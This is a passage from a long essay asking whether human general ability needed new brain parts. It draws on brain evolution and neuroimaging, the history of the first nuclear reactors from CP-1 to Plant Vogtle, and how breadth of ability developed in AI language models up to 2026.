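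NOTCH2NL is a small family of genes that also began as partial copies. Two teams, led by Ian Fiddes and Ikuo Suzuki, reported in 2018 that these genes keep stem cells dividing for longer before they turn into neurons. Some people have missing or extra copies of the stretch of chromosome that contains these genes. Missing copies often go with an unusually small head and extra copies with a large one, though the stretch also contains other genes. *The case for DUF1220 domain dosage as a primary contributor* proposes a similar role for another piece of DNA, which has more copies in species with bigger brains.

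These genes are additions, but they mainly provide more cortex of a familiar kind. If every stem cell divided one extra time, the number of neurons would double, and the threefold difference between chimpanzees and humans is only about 1.6 doublings. Real development is less tidy, but this calculation shows that a small change in timing can produce a very large change in size.

In 2012 Cécile Charrier and colleagues found that a third new gene, SRGAP2C, slows the maturing of the spines on which neurons receive signals. In mice, it left neurons with more of these spines, and longer ones. This affects how a neuron learns or takes in information, and enlarging an ape's brain would not produce it. We can't tell from mouse experiments how much of human thinking depends on this change.

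Neanderthals and Denisovans, an extinct group related to them, also had ARHGAP11B and NOTCH2NL, so these genes belong to the first transition and cannot explain anything unique to *Homo sapiens*.

### A common factor in other primates

If an animal's abilities already rose and fell together, a bigger brain would be expected to widen them. In 2011 Simon Reader, Yfke Hager and Kevin Laland collected published reports of five kinds of behaviour in 62 primate species: new inventions, learning from others, tool use, deception, and the extraction of hidden food. They adjusted their counts because researchers watch some species much more than others. Species that scored highly on one kind of behaviour tended to score highly on the rest. A single combined score accounted for much of the variation, and species with higher combined scores tended to have larger brains and to learn better in captivity.

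"The Evolution of Primate General and Cultural Intelligence" concluded that social and technical abilities had evolved together, which is hard to reconcile with a mind made of modules that each evolved separately. It also found that high general intelligence had evolved independently at least four times, in capuchins, baboons, macaques and great apes. This gives some support to Soares's idea that many paths lead to general reasoning, although only one of those lines produced a species that built nuclear reactors.

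The study cannot show that the behaviours use the same mental operations, because a bigger brain may improve several separate abilities at once. Reports from the wild also depend on what the observer counts as deception.

In 2017, Judith Burkart, Michèle Schubiger and Carel van Schaik reviewed tests of individual animals and found that the results for rodents and primates were consistent with a general factor. They warned that nobody had established that this factor measures general intelligence. An animal that is calm around people, or likes the food offered, will do better on every test. The findings suggest that some breadth of ability is older than humans, but they leave open whether apes and humans share one ability or a set of correlated ones.

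### A rounder skull

The second transition begins with the first *Homo sapiens*, about 300,000 years ago. Their brains were already as large as those of people today, but their braincases were long and low. Neubauer, Hublin and Gunz (2018), in *The evolution of modern human brain shape*, scanned 20 fossil *Homo sapiens* skulls and made digital casts of their interiors. The shape of the casts became gradually rounder over time, and matched that of present-day humans between about 100,000 and 35,000 years ago.

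The cerebellum and the parietal region, towards the top and back of the head, bulged in particular. The Max Planck Society's *Modern human brain organization emerged only recently* (2018) lists numerical processing and tool use among the many functions of the parietal region. A late change in these two areas would be a natural candidate for a new part, since engineers need both abilities.

But the shape of a cast depends on the face and the base of the skull as well as the brain. The brain almost stops growing at five or six, while the face keeps growing until adulthood, so if a different brain caused the long shape, young children should already have it. Zollikofer, Bienvenu and colleagues (2022) tested this in *Endocranial ontogeny and evolution in early Homo sapiens*. They restored the skulls of a child and an adult who lived at Herto, in Ethiopia, 160,000 years ago, and compared them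 with others from Israel. The casts of fossil children did not differ significantly from those of living children (*P* = 0.36), but the casts of fossil adults did differ from those of living adults (*P* = 0.002). They concluded that the brain had not changed substantially in 200,000 years and that faces had become smaller, perhaps because of changes in diet or breathing.

The sample included only three fossil children, all at the edge of the modern range. With so few, a real difference could easily fail to reach statistical significance.

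In *The evolution of modern human brain organization*, Neubauer gives a reason to doubt that the face caused the rounding, which began long after modern faces and large brains had appeared. But Zollikofer and colleagues found that over the past 160,000 years the face shrank a great deal and changed only moderately in shape, so an early face could have looked modern and still been big enough to stretch the base of the skull.

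Genetic evidence gives the other side some support. Gunz, Tilot and colleagues (2019), in *Neandertal Introgression Sheds Light on Modern Human Endocranial Globularity*, compared brain scans and DNA from several thousand living people. Some Neanderthal variants were associated with slightly less rounded heads, and these variants affect the activity of genes involved in making neurons and insulating their fibres. The shape of the braincase therefore probably depends partly on the brain, even if the face also contributes.

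Neither result contradicts the premise that people learned engineering without new brain parts for it, because brain shape was modern by 35,000 years ago, about 30,000 years before written arithmetic. A late reorganisation would matter more for the analogy with AI. It would mean that brains reached full size some 200,000 years before modern behaviour arrived, and that a change in organisation, not size, accompanied its arrival.

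The ancestry of living people is evidence against a decisive late change in the brain. In 2017 Carina Schlebusch and colleagues estimated that the ancestors of the Khoe-San peoples of southern Africa began to separate from everyone else's 260,000 to 350,000 years ago. People in both branches have complex language and can learn engineering. If the change that made these abilities possible came after the split, it must have happened twice or spread through later intermarriage. Intermarriage did occur, so this evidence weakens the idea but doesn't refute it.

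### Selection since the last Ice Age

Step 3 of the argument assumes that selection has had little time to act since farming began. Recent work on ancient DNA shows that selection did more in that time than most geneticists thought. Akbari, Perry and colleagues (2026), in *Ancient DNA reveals pervasive directional selection across West Eurasia*, analysed the DNA of 15,836 people who lived in Europe and the Near East during the past 18,000 years.

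Migration makes such data hard to interpret, because a new population brings its own gene frequencies. The team therefore tested whether the date when people lived helped predict how common a variant was, after accounting for how closely they were related. A variant that rose steadily in many places was probably useful. Steady selection of this kind caused only about 2 per cent of all the changes in frequency, but there were so many changes that 479 places in the genome passed a strict test. The blood group B variant, for example, rose from almost nothing to about 10 per cent in 6,000 years.

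The team also looked at traits that depend on very many variants. They scored each trait by adding up the variants a person carries, weighted by how strongly each is associated with the trait in living people. The score for intelligence test results rose by 0.74 standard deviations over ten thousand years, and the score for years of schooling rose by 0.63. Most of the rise came before 2,000 years ago. The score for brain volume showed no sign of selection.

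Other geneticists accept many of the 479 results but are less sure about these scores. Sasha Gusev said the findings "still require a leap of faith", and Iain Mathieson, who led the same laboratory's earlier survey, was less convinced by the evidence on traits that involve many genes (Zimmer, The New York Times, 2026). Uncorrected differences between populations can look like selection. Akbari and colleagues checked for this using the same variants' effects on schooling in East Asia, where such errors should differ, and found the same trend.

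It is also unclear what selection was favouring, since there were no schools or intelligence tests for most of the period. David Reich, a co-author, told Patel in *Why the Bronze Age was an inflection point in human evolution* that variants predicting schooling are also associated with body fat, walking pace and the age at which women have their first child. He wondered whether selection was favouring something like a willingness to defer rewards.

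Patel remarked that a rise of one standard deviation would move the median person to the 85th percentile. That is true of the genetic score, but the score predicts only part of a person's test result. In 2018 James Lee and colleagues built scores that explained 7 to 10 per cent of the variation in cognitive performance. At 10 per cent, a rise of one standard deviation in the score corresponds to a rise of √0.1, or about 0.32, standard deviations on the test. A rise of 0.74 in the score would then raise test results by about 0.23 standard deviations, or 3.5 IQ points. The true shift could be larger, since the score misses many relevant variants. But in many countries average test results rose by about three points a decade during the twentieth century, far too fast for genetic change to be the cause.

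The ancient DNA refutes the claim that human brains cannot have changed since the Stone Age. But it shows only small shifts in the frequency of variants, most of which had existed for a long time, and no new organ or circuit. The team studied only one part of the world, while engineers come from every part. Selection may have made some populations slightly better or worse at something that helps in school, but there is no sign that it produced the ability to do engineering.

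### Flint-knappers in the scanner

If no part of the brain is specific to engineering, engineers must be using parts that previously did other work. According to the five-step argument, that work included toolmaking, so Dietrich Stout and his colleagues have studied which parts of the brain toolmaking uses.

People can't make stone tools inside a brain scanner, so in a 2008 study Stout's team injected three expert knappers with a tracer that collects in active brain cells, let them work, and scanned them afterwards. Making simple flakes activated regions that coordinate hand and eye. Making late Acheulean hand axes, the finely shaped kind found at Boxgrove, also activated the right-hemisphere counterpart of Broca's area, a region in the left frontal lobe that is important for speech. Stout took this as a sign that toolmaking and language share a capacity for organising long sequences of action.

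Erin Hecht, Stout and colleagues then trained six volunteers in toolmaking over two years and scanned them three times, publishing the results in 2015. Fibres linking the parietal and frontal lobes changed during the months of heavy practice, and the change partly reversed when practice fell off. Volunteers who had trained for longer changed more. Hecht had also compared one of these bundles in humans and chimpanzees, and found that it reaches further forward into the frontal lobe in humans. This difference in wiring is in a place where toolmaking could have helped to produce it.

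In a companion experiment, volunteers in a scanner looked at half-finished tools and judged whether a planned blow made sense. The task engaged the upper part of the prefrontal cortex, and volunteers who judged strategy well were better at making hand axes, though not simple flakes. Planning a hand axe thus uses some of the same brain areas people use to plan other things.

But the change in the fibres is weaker evidence about evolution than it looks. In 2009 Jan Scholz and colleagues found that six weeks of learning to juggle also changed parietal white matter, and juggling is not thought to have shaped the evolution of the human brain. Training studies can show which regions a skill uses in modern adults, but not that selection for the skill enlarged those regions or that *Homo heidelbergensis* used the same ones.

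The link with language may come from the way people learn. In 2017, Shelby Putt and colleagues taught 31 people to make stone tools, some with spoken instruction and some without, and recorded their brain activity with light sensors on the scalp. Only those who heard spoken instructions used the right-hemisphere counterpart of Broca's area. They may have been silently repeating what the instructor said.

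### Mathematicians and older circuits

Mathematics is closer to reactor design than making stone tools is, and it is too recent for natural selection to have produced new brain parts for it. Marie Amalric and Stanislas Dehaene (2016) scanned the brains of 15 professional mathematicians and 15 academics of equal standing in other fields. Participants listened to statements and had a few seconds to judge each one true, false or meaningless. Some statements were about algebra, analysis, topology or geometry, and others were about subjects such as history.

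In the mathematicians, statements from all four branches of mathematics activated the same regions, which were the intraparietal sulci (grooves in the parietal lobes) and parts of the prefrontal cortex and lower temporal lobes. The regions for language and general knowledge, which the historical statements engaged, contributed little. The other academics could not follow the advanced mathematics and did not show this pattern for it. But simple numbers and formulas activated the same sites in them, so higher mathematics seems to build on circuits that everyone uses to deal with quantity. In 2018 Amalric and Dehaene found much the same network in three blind mathematicians, which suggests that it does not depend on seeing diagrams.

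Dehaene's explanation is that culture recycles brain circuits. A new skill takes over a circuit whose older job was similar enough, and the circuit's original limits still affect how people learn the skill. His best example is reading. In 2010 his team scanned 63 adults, some of whom had never learned to read. The better someone could read, the more a patch on the underside of their left temporal lobe responded to writing. In good readers, the same patch responded slightly less to faces. The mathematicians showed a similar reduction in response to faces next to the areas that responded to numbers.

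Recycling implies that learning a new skill can weaken an older one, as Goldfeder and colleagues argue, but the loss seems small, since readers recognise faces perfectly well. It also implies that people should most easily learn skills that suit an older circuit, which would explain why reactor designers represent their physics with curves and diagrams.

The theory fits either form of the fourth step in the argument. An ensemble of old abilities would be recycled one by one, while a common core would be recycled again and again. Brain scans provide a candidate for the common core. In 2013 Evelina Fedorenko, John Duncan and Nancy Kanwisher scanned 40 people doing easy and hard versions of seven very different tasks, including arithmetic and remembering locations. Certain patches of frontal and parietal cortex were more active during the hard version of each task. These patches lie in some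 of the same broad areas as the regions that the knappers and mathematicians used.

However, two tasks can activate the same area of the brain in a scan without using it in the same way. A typical scan divides the brain into cubes about three millimetres across, each containing several hundred thousand neurons. One set of neurons in a cube might plan the next blow to a stone tool and a different set might compare two quantities, yet the scans would look the same. Even when both tasks use the same neurons, those neurons may only be supplying the attention or effort that every hard task needs.

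Transfer is a better test. If two skills share a computation that improves with practice, training one should improve the other. In 2016, Monica Melby-Lervåg, Thomas Redick and Charles Hulme combined the results of 87 publications on memory training, which exercises many of these frontal and parietal regions. The training made people better at similar memory tasks but did not convincingly improve their reasoning or arithmetic. A defender of the common core can reply that the shared machinery is already fully developed in adults and that practice only teaches them how to apply it. That would fit the human record, but it would also mean that training one skill is not enough to strengthen the core.

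## What it took to build the first reactors, and what it takes now

Brain scans can show which regions engineers use, but they reveal little about where engineering solutions come from. The history of the nuclear reactor tells us more, because the people who built the first reactors recorded what they knew and when and how they learned it. In December 1938, chemists in Berlin found the first clear sign that uranium atoms can split, and less than four years later physicists in Chicago had a reactor running.

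### From barium to Chicago

Otto Hahn and Fritz Strassmann bombarded uranium with neutrons, the uncharged particles found in atomic nuclei. Among the products they found barium, an element little more than half as heavy as uranium. They had only traces of it, so identifying it with certainty took expert chemistry. The physicists Lise Meitner and Otto Frisch then worked out that the uranium nucleus had split in two, and that each split must release millions of times more energy than a chemical reaction does.

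A chain reaction requires each fission, or splitting of a nucleus, to release neutrons that split more nuclei. By March 1939 groups in Paris and New York had both detected such neutrons. In New York, Enrico Fermi and two graduate students put a glass bulb of uranium oxide into a tank of water with a neutron source, and counted more neutrons than when the bulb was empty. They estimated that each fission released about two neutrons.

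Most of these neutrons do not cause fission. Only 0.7 per cent of natural uranium is uranium-235, which splits readily. The rest is uranium-238, which tends to capture fast neutrons without splitting. But a slow neutron is over 200 times as likely to split a given uranium-235 nucleus as to be captured by a given uranium-238 nucleus. Uranium-238 is about 140 times as common, so for slow neutrons fission is about 1.4 times as likely as capture. A builder therefore needs a moderator, a material that slows neutrons down without absorbing many of them. Ordinary water absorbs too many, which left graphite and heavy water, a rare form of water containing a heavier kind of hydrogen. Fermi and the physicist Leo Szilard also realised that they should spread the uranium through the graphite in lumps. *Enrico Fermi and the Physics and Engineering of a nuclear pile* (2008) explains that they arranged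 the lumps in a regular lattice. Neutrons could then slow down in the graphite, away from the uranium-238.

Fermi and Szilard could work this out on paper, but they had to take measurements to find out whether a batch of graphite or uranium was good enough. Reed (2020), in *Piles of piles*, counted about 90 reactors and test assemblies, then known as piles, that six countries built between 1939 and the end of 1946, about 60 of them American. Fermi's group used many of them to measure *k*, the number of neutrons in one generation divided by the number in the generation before. A chain reaction dies out if *k* is below 1 and grows if it is above 1.

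| Test pile | Reported in 1942 | What the group used | *k* |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | March | Uranium oxide in iron cans | 0.87 |
| 2 | April | Pressed lumps without cans, heated to drive off moisture | 0.918 |
| 9 | July | Very pure oxide | 1.004 |
| 10 | August | An oxide with less oxygen in it | 1.014 |
| 27 | November | Better graphite throughout | 1.039 |

Pile 1 already had the lattice, so the later gains came from better materials and trying things out. Fermi wrote in *Experimental Production of a Divergent Chain Reaction* (1952), his report on the first reactor, that obtaining enough very pure graphite and uranium had probably been the greatest single difficulty.

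The values in the table are for an infinitely large pile. In a real pile, neutrons escape through the surface, so the group had to work out how big to build it. On 16 November 1942 they began stacking graphite bricks in a squash court at the University of Chicago, working in two twelve-hour shifts. Every night they left a piece of indium foil near the centre, and the next morning they measured *A*, how radioactive the neutrons had made it. If *k* for the lattice had been exactly 1, *R*²/*A*, where *R* is the pile's effective radius, would have stayed constant as the pile grew. When *k* is above 1, *R*²/*A* falls as the pile grows and reaches zero when the pile can sustain a chain reaction.

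Fermi's figure for *R*²/*A* was 390 at layer 15, 149 at layer 36, 25 at layer 51 and 9.5 at layer 54. A straight line through the last two points reaches zero just before layer 56, and the group stopped at layer 57. Their earlier calculations had been less accurate. According to *Atomic Energy for Military Purposes* (the Smyth Report), the official American account of 1945, the pile needed only three quarters of the height that the most cautious estimates had called for.

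On 2 December an assistant gradually pulled out the last control rod, which contained cadmium that absorbed neutrons and held the reaction back. After each of the earlier pulls, the neutron count rose and then levelled off, because every chain still died out. Just after the last pull, according to Atomic Archive's *Time Out for Lunch*, Fermi said that this time the trace on the recorder "will not level off". The trace kept climbing, as he predicted. The pile, Chicago Pile-1 (CP-1), ran for 28 minutes and reached about half a watt.

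### The same physics in Germany

German physicists started from the same discoveries but never achieved a chain reaction. In January 1941 Walther Bothe measured how far slow neutrons travel through a ball of supposedly pure graphite before something captures them. He got about 35 centimetres, but the correct figure is about 50. The German groups abandoned graphite as a moderator and relied on heavy water from Norway, and Allied bombers and commandos repeatedly disrupted the supply.

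Impurities in the graphite were probably to blame. Boron, for example, absorbs neutrons so strongly that tiny amounts can ruin a batch. Fermi's group knew that early supplies contained it, and built a pile to measure its effect. Wolfgang Müller's account, translated in *Myths of Nuclear Graphite in World War II, with Original Translations* (2024), suggests that Bothe probably suspected impurities too, but nobody analysed the graphite in detail.

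The German failure had other causes besides this one measurement. Werner Heisenberg, who had won a Nobel Prize for his part in creating quantum mechanics, preferred to arrange uranium in plates even after a rival group under Kurt Diebner got better results with cubes. He also thought that a pile would settle at a safe temperature of about 800 °C by itself, so his groups built piles without control rods. When they used cubes in 1945, they left gaps of only 5 to 8 centimetres, although neutrons need about 11 centimetres of heavy water to slow down. Heisenberg's obvious general ability did not protect him from these mistakes. He had built far fewer piles than Fermi, so he had fewer chances to find out that he was wrong.

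The first Soviet reactor, which started on 25 December 1946, was a copy of a test reactor at Hanford, the American plutonium works in Washington State. Its builders were able engineers, but they worked from plans that spies had obtained.

### Why people could control the pile by hand

When the group took out all the cadmium, CP-1 had a *k* of about 1.0006, so 10,000 neutrons in one generation became 10,006 in the next. The increase is small, but a generation in such a pile takes only about a millisecond, so there are about 1,000 generations in a second.

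If every neutron had appeared at the moment of fission, the power would have grown by a factor of 1.0006^1000, or about 1.8, every second. Engineers describe growth like this by the reactor period *T*, the time in which power rises by a factor of *e*, or about 2.72:

*T* = ℓ / (*k* − 1) = 0.001 / 0.0006 ≈ 1.7 seconds

Here ℓ is the time between generations. At this rate the power would grow by a factor of about 4 × 10^15 in one minute, if the pile survived that long. People are poor at judging such growth. When William Wagenaar and Sabato Sagaria asked people in 1975 to continue a steeply growing series of pollution figures, most guesses were far too low.

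CP-1 was controllable because uranium releases some of its neutrons late. Most are released as the nucleus splits, but a few come from its radioactive fragments after they have decayed. According to *Nuclear fission* (2026), these late neutrons make up about 0.65 per cent of the neutrons from uranium-235. Each generation of neutrons in CP-1 was 1.0006 times as large as the last. Without the late neutrons, it would have been only 1.0006 × 0.9935 = 0.994 times as large, and the reaction would have died out. The reaction could therefore grow only as fast as the late neutrons arrived.

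On average they arrive about 13 seconds late. Most neutrons have a generation time of a millisecond, but the average over all of them is much longer:

0.001 + 0.0065 × 13 ≈ 0.086 seconds

The 2021 paper *Time-dependent Monte Carlo in fissile systems with beta-delayed neutron precursors* uses almost the same average, 0.08 seconds. Dividing 0.086 by 0.0006 gives a period of 143 seconds, or nearly two and a half minutes. This is a slight overestimate. While the power is rising, the latest neutrons come from fissions that happened when the power was lower, so there are fewer of them than the average assumes. To allow for this, physicists sort the late neutrons into groups by the half-life of the fragments that release them:

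*k* − 1 ≈ ℓ/*T* + Σ β*ᵢ* / (1 + λ*ᵢT*)

In this equation β*ᵢ* is the share of all neutrons that belong to group *i*, and λ*ᵢ* is the rate at which its fragments decay. With the modern values for six groups, whose half-lives range from 0.23 to 56 seconds, a period of 111 seconds satisfies the equation. Fermi reported that the intensity doubled about every minute, which corresponds to a period of 87 seconds, and he put the relaxation time at about two minutes. The calculated period lies between his two figures.

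An operator can easily respond to growth on that scale. Fermi described letting the power rise for a few minutes, pushing the rod back to about the critical position, and occasionally moving it a centimetre or two after that, mostly to make up for changes in air pressure. With one of the rods a centimetre from the critical position, the relaxation time was about four hours.

Physicists in 1942 had to measure the late neutrons because nobody could have derived them from general principles. The Smyth Report describes how Arthur Snell and two colleagues did it that spring. They packed 106 pounds of uranium oxide into a tinned-iron shell beside the target of Chicago's cyclotron, a machine that produced neutrons by firing particles at beryllium. Then they switched off the beam and filmed a neutron counter as the last neutrons came in. They found four half-lives, of 57, 24, 7 and 2.5 seconds, which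 are close to modern values. But their estimate that late neutrons made up 1.0 per cent of the total, plus or minus 0.2, was about one and a half times the modern figure.

That error could have been dangerous. Designers planned to give a typical pile a *k* of 1.01 with every control rod out, and to let no single rod change *k* by more than 0.002. By the modern figure, the chain reaction in such a pile would grow on prompt neutrons alone if all the rods came out. A training text from the IAEA, the United Nations' nuclear agency, gives an example of a reactor in this state whose power would rise by a factor of 2 × 10^86 in one second. The limit on each rod provided a margin against an error that nobody knew about. CP-1 was much further from danger, because its excess of 0.0006 was less than a tenth of the share of late neutrons.

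Reactor engineers were also lucky. If the fragments of split uranium did not release some neutrons after a delay, people with the same abilities would have found reactors far harder to control and might have built none.

### Xenon at Hanford

The Manhattan Project, the American programme to build an atomic bomb, wanted reactors to produce plutonium. Its next step was an air-cooled reactor at Oak Ridge, Tennessee, which started in November 1943 and eventually ran at four million watts. At Hanford, the chemical company DuPont built the much larger B reactor, with a planned power of 250 million watts. The National Park Service's *Hanford* dates the start of construction to October 1943, and the reactor first ran on 26 September 1944.

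The reactor stopped within about a day, its power falling even as operators pulled the control rods further and further out. Crawford Greenewalt, a DuPont engineer, plotted the readings that night and thought the smooth curve was a sign of radioactive decay. In the Atomic Heritage Foundation's *The Control Room*, he remembers leaving his notes at the reactor, going to bed at two or three in the morning, and getting up to find that his colleagues had solved the problem.

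Fission produces radioactive iodine, half of which decays into xenon-135 in about seven hours. A xenon-135 nucleus is several thousand times as likely to absorb a slow neutron as a uranium-235 nucleus is to split. As xenon builds up, it absorbs more of the neutrons that the chain reaction needs, until the reaction stops. The xenon then gradually decays and the reactor can start again, but the cycle repeats. The physicist John Wheeler suggested iodine and xenon as the cause, and Fermi confirmed it by calculation. They also needed to know how strongly xenon absorbs neutrons. According to *Scientific Spirit of Chien-Shiung Wu* (2025), the physicist Emilio Segrè disclosed that he and Wu, his former student at Berkeley, had obtained the data before the war.

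CP-1 could not have revealed the problem because it ran at no more than 200 watts, too little to make a significant amount of xenon. The Oak Ridge reactor had shown only inconclusive hints of it. The Chicago measurements and the theory built on them were sound, but the B reactor was more than a million times as powerful as CP-1.

DuPont had built in a margin without knowing what it would be for. Fermi had calculated that 1,500 tubes of uranium would be enough. George Graves, another DuPont engineer, argued for more, and Greenewalt persuaded General Leslie Groves, who ran the Manhattan Project, to pay for about 500 extra. Atomic Archive's *The Manhattan Project* records that some scientists complained that the company was too cautious. Operators filled the extra tubes with uranium, which raised *k* enough to outweigh the xenon, and B reached full power in February 1945. Its plutonium went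 into the bomb that destroyed Nagasaki.

DuPont's engineers knew much less nuclear physics than Fermi, but they had experience of chemical plants that did not work as planned, and they carried their habit of allowing for the unexpected into a field they had barely entered. This is an example of transfer, but of a professional custom that companies pass on to their engineers. The diagnosis, by contrast, took a few days and came from individuals reasoning about something no earlier generation had met. Without the spare tubes, though, they would have had no quick way to fix the problem once they understood it.

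### Power stations and a lost craft

To make electricity, engineers had to turn a reactor's heat into steam and keep doing so for years. An experimental reactor in Idaho lit four light bulbs in December 1951. The Soviet Union connected a small station at Obninsk to the grid in 1954, Britain opened Calder Hall in 1956, and the United States started its Shippingport plant in 1957.

Much of the new knowledge concerned materials. Designers wanted a metal casing for the fuel that would survive hot water and absorb few neutrons. Zirconium resisted hot water well but seemed to absorb too many neutrons, until researchers at Oak Ridge and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology found that the absorption came from hafnium, a similar metal that occurs in the same ore. Bothe had missed the effect of impurities in the same way when he measured graphite.

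By the end of the 1980s Americans had built more than a hundred power reactors, two of them at Plant Vogtle in Georgia, which began operating in 1987 and 1989. Utilities had already stopped ordering new ones in the late 1970s. When Georgia Power and its partners added two more at the same site, Fortune (2023) called them the first US reactors built from scratch in decades. The official figures are in the U.S. Energy Information Administration's *Plant Vogtle Unit 4 begins commercial operation* (2024):

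| | Planned | Actual |
|---|---|---|
| Unit 3 in operation | 2016 | July 2023 |
| Unit 4 in operation | 2017 | April 2024 |
| Total cost | $14 billion | More than $30 billion |

Each unit produces 1,114 megawatts, so the plant cost at least $13,500 per kilowatt. The total leaves out some of what the builders spent. In 2022 the American Nuclear Society's *Vogtle project update* quoted an estimate of more than $34 billion, including $3.68 billion that the original contractor, Westinghouse, had paid the owners after going bankrupt. Building large modules in factories and assembling them on site was supposed to be cheaper, but Fortune reported that this did not work out.

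A good part of the trouble at Vogtle seems to have come from its new Westinghouse design, the AP1000, which no American plant had used before. First versions of complicated things are often late. China started building its first AP1000 in 2009, when it had many crews at work on other reactors, and that unit still entered service about five years late, in 2018. The Chinese delay was shorter than Vogtle's, however, which is consistent with some loss of skill in the United States, as Henrich's equation would predict for a craft with too few learners.

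If Americans did forget something, it was probably the practical knowledge of construction rather than reactor physics. The AP1000 was simpler than earlier designs and can shut itself down without an operator or outside power. American companies also continued to run the world's largest nuclear fleet, which supplied nearly 19 per cent of the country's electricity in 2023. They kept the knowledge they used every day, but they had the least practice in construction, such as knowing which supplier can deliver a part to nuclear standards and which job has to wait for another. People learn much of this on site, and it leaves the industry when they retire.

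Lack of experience cannot be the whole explanation, because nobody had built a large reactor in 1943 and DuPont still finished Hanford B in about a year. But B had no containment building, sent its cooling water back to the Columbia River and generated no electricity. It also had wartime priority and a government prepared to pay almost anything. The engineers at Vogtle had a harder problem, because they had to build something that should run safely for decades and convince a regulator of that beforehand. They were able people who knew more than DuPont's engineers had but had less recent practice.

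### Four kinds of work

Individual physicists reasoned their way to the lattice and to the explanation of the Hanford shutdown, both in a novel domain. This is the best support the reactor's history gives to the view that one general ability serves every domain. But these physicists had years of training, and Fermi had been experimenting with neutrons since 1934. Heisenberg and Bothe had the same kind of brain and reached wrong conclusions. So the evidence again favours a general ability to learn, which doesn't guarantee correct answers without enough feedback.

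Fermi relied on mathematics that others had developed long before. Jacob Bernoulli studied the kind of growth that the reactor period measures while working on compound interest in the seventeenth century, and the equation for neutrons spreading through graphite resembles the one Joseph Fourier published for heat in 1822. This supports the view that human problem-solving depends mostly on accumulated culture. But it also gives some support to the idea of a common core, since interest, heat and neutrons follow similar equations, and someone who has learned one of them has less to learn about the others. Human ability may therefore look general partly because of the mathematics, which anybody can learn.

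Instruments and experiments made up for things that human minds do badly. Fermi's counters and recorders registered neutrons as clicks and a line on paper, which people could hear and see. This fits the view that human minds are specialised, though that view less easily explains how specialised minds invented the instruments.

The importance of organisation is the most direct support for the cultural view. American funding for the research grew from an initial $1,500 in 1939 to nearly $2 billion, while German physicists worked in competing groups that came under new control several times. Reed blames the German failure on the lack of steady funding, priority, staff and vigorous management, and thinks the political environment also mattered. An organisation also lets specialists combine their skills, as Fermi and the DuPont engineers did at Hanford.

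The builders needed all four contributions, so we cannot decide between the views by working out how much of the reactor came from reasoning and how much from organisation. The comparison with Germany does not settle the matter either. The two programmes differed in money, materials, management and exposure to bombing all at once, and a difference between them can only show the effect of things that varied. Their physicists had the same kind of brain, so general ability could have been indispensable to both programmes without showing up in the comparison.

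To see what the brain contributed, researchers would have to give different learners the same inherited knowledge. They can't do that with human history, because no other species has been able to read what humans wrote. They can do it with AI systems by training different learners on the same data.

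## Whether abilities in different domains arrive together in AI systems

Since 2020, AI companies have trained many successive language models on much the same text, a large part of what people have written down. The companies also changed the models' size, design and training along the way, so this is not a controlled comparison. But several people had recorded predictions about what such systems would and would not be able to do.

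### Expectations from 2008 and 2021

In 2008 Hanson expected AI systems to need separate training for many domains, while Yudkowsky expected a sufficiently complex architecture to cover many domains at once. In 2020 OpenAI introduced GPT-3, which had learned by predicting the next word, or part of a word, in a very large collection of text. It could translate, answer questions and write simple programs without separate training for each task. In a September 2021 discussion, Ngo and Yudkowsky both took it as evidence against Hanson's view. Yudkowsky added that GPT-3's architecture was simpler than the kind he had argued for in 2008, yet it generalised more than he had claimed a complex one would.

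He suspected that "Stack More Layers alone", his name for only enlarging the network, would not lead to a "GPT-6 which is a true AGI" (artificial general intelligence). GPT-3 seemed to him to combine a huge number of shallow memorised patterns, which is not how natural selection built humans.

Later that year, Ngo and Yudkowsky returned to the subject. Yudkowsky granted that GPT-3 was some evidence for the view of Dario Amodei, who had worked on it and expected scale to go on paying off. But he was not convinced that the same architecture would match people if it had 300 trillion parameters (the adjustable values in a network), about 1,700 times as many as GPT-3. He thought GPT-3 had more breadth but less depth than someone at the tenth percentile of human intelligence, who could learn to multiply six-digit numbers if well paid, which GPT-3 could not do. A later model might hold its own against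 an economics professor by paraphrasing arguments from the internet, but in his view that would not enable it to do science or invent the hand axe.

Ngo thought AI systems would surpass people of low ability at research before becoming general. Those people's brains are nearly the same as Einstein's, so he would have been surprised if narrow systems had then stalled before reaching Einstein's level. Yudkowsky suspected that narrow training would stop improving systems before they matched even the least able people.

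### What reasoning training added to scale

The early models learned by predicting text and then from people's ratings of their answers. Reasoning training, which spread through the industry from late 2024, adds practice at solving problems. The model writes out a long chain of steps, a program checks the final answer, and training makes chains that reach a correct answer more likely.

In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek published results for one model before and after such training. The model's score on a hard American school mathematics competition rose from 15.6 to 71.0 per cent, though its network was no larger. ARC Prize (2025), a foundation that runs tests of AI reasoning, considered the arrival of reasoning systems as important as the invention of language models.

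Researchers disagree about what the training adds. Later in 2025, Yang Yue and colleagues compared models with and without it, giving each many attempts at every problem. The trained models did better with one or a few attempts, but with enough attempts, those without it solved at least as many problems. This suggests that the training mostly made models more reliable at reasoning they could already produce occasionally. Wallace similarly described his contemporaries' mathematical ability as latent and brought out by education.

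OpenAI released GPT-6 in September 2026, but its developers had done far more than stack layers. Companies had stopped relying on scale alone, so Yudkowsky's doubt about scale alone never got a clean test. DeepSeek changed how it trained its network but kept the architecture. The parallel in human history would be schooling, or a change in what the brain finds rewarding, more than a new brain part.

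### Mathematics in 2026

By the end of 2026, general-purpose models from three companies had proved theorems that mathematicians had tried to prove for decades. The most famous proof is that of the Riemann hypothesis, by Claude and Alpöge in November. OpenAI's models proved the local smoothing conjecture, about how sharply waves can focus, in October. According to Nakanune.ru's *ИИ решил еще две важные математические задачи* (2026), researchers at Google and in Illinois used the model Gemini 4 Carbon to prove the three-dimensional case of Hugo Hadwiger's 1957 conjecture, that eight smaller copies of any convex solid are enough to cover it. A cube needs all eight, one for each corner. Claude also proved Leslie Valiant's 1979 conjecture in the theory of how many additions and multiplications a calculation needs.

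Claude also writes software. In July, Alberto reported in the newsletter article *OpenAI GPT-5.6* that OpenAI said its model GPT-5.6 Sol had carried out the final stages of training a smaller model on its own. So one family of models programs, proves theorems and does some AI research.

In 2021 Yudkowsky imagined a shallow theorem-prover, a specialist that would learn patterns of proof by playing against itself. The systems of 2026 were instead trained on text about every subject, but that does not show that they abstract mathematics deeply. Claude's proof of the Riemann hypothesis first appeared as 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step. Michael Rubinstein, who ran independent checks, also confirmed a 76,000-line version that followed five days later (*Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, 2026). A system that found the proof by insight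 might have started closer to the short version, but formal proofs also contain a lot of routine detail, so length is poor evidence about depth.

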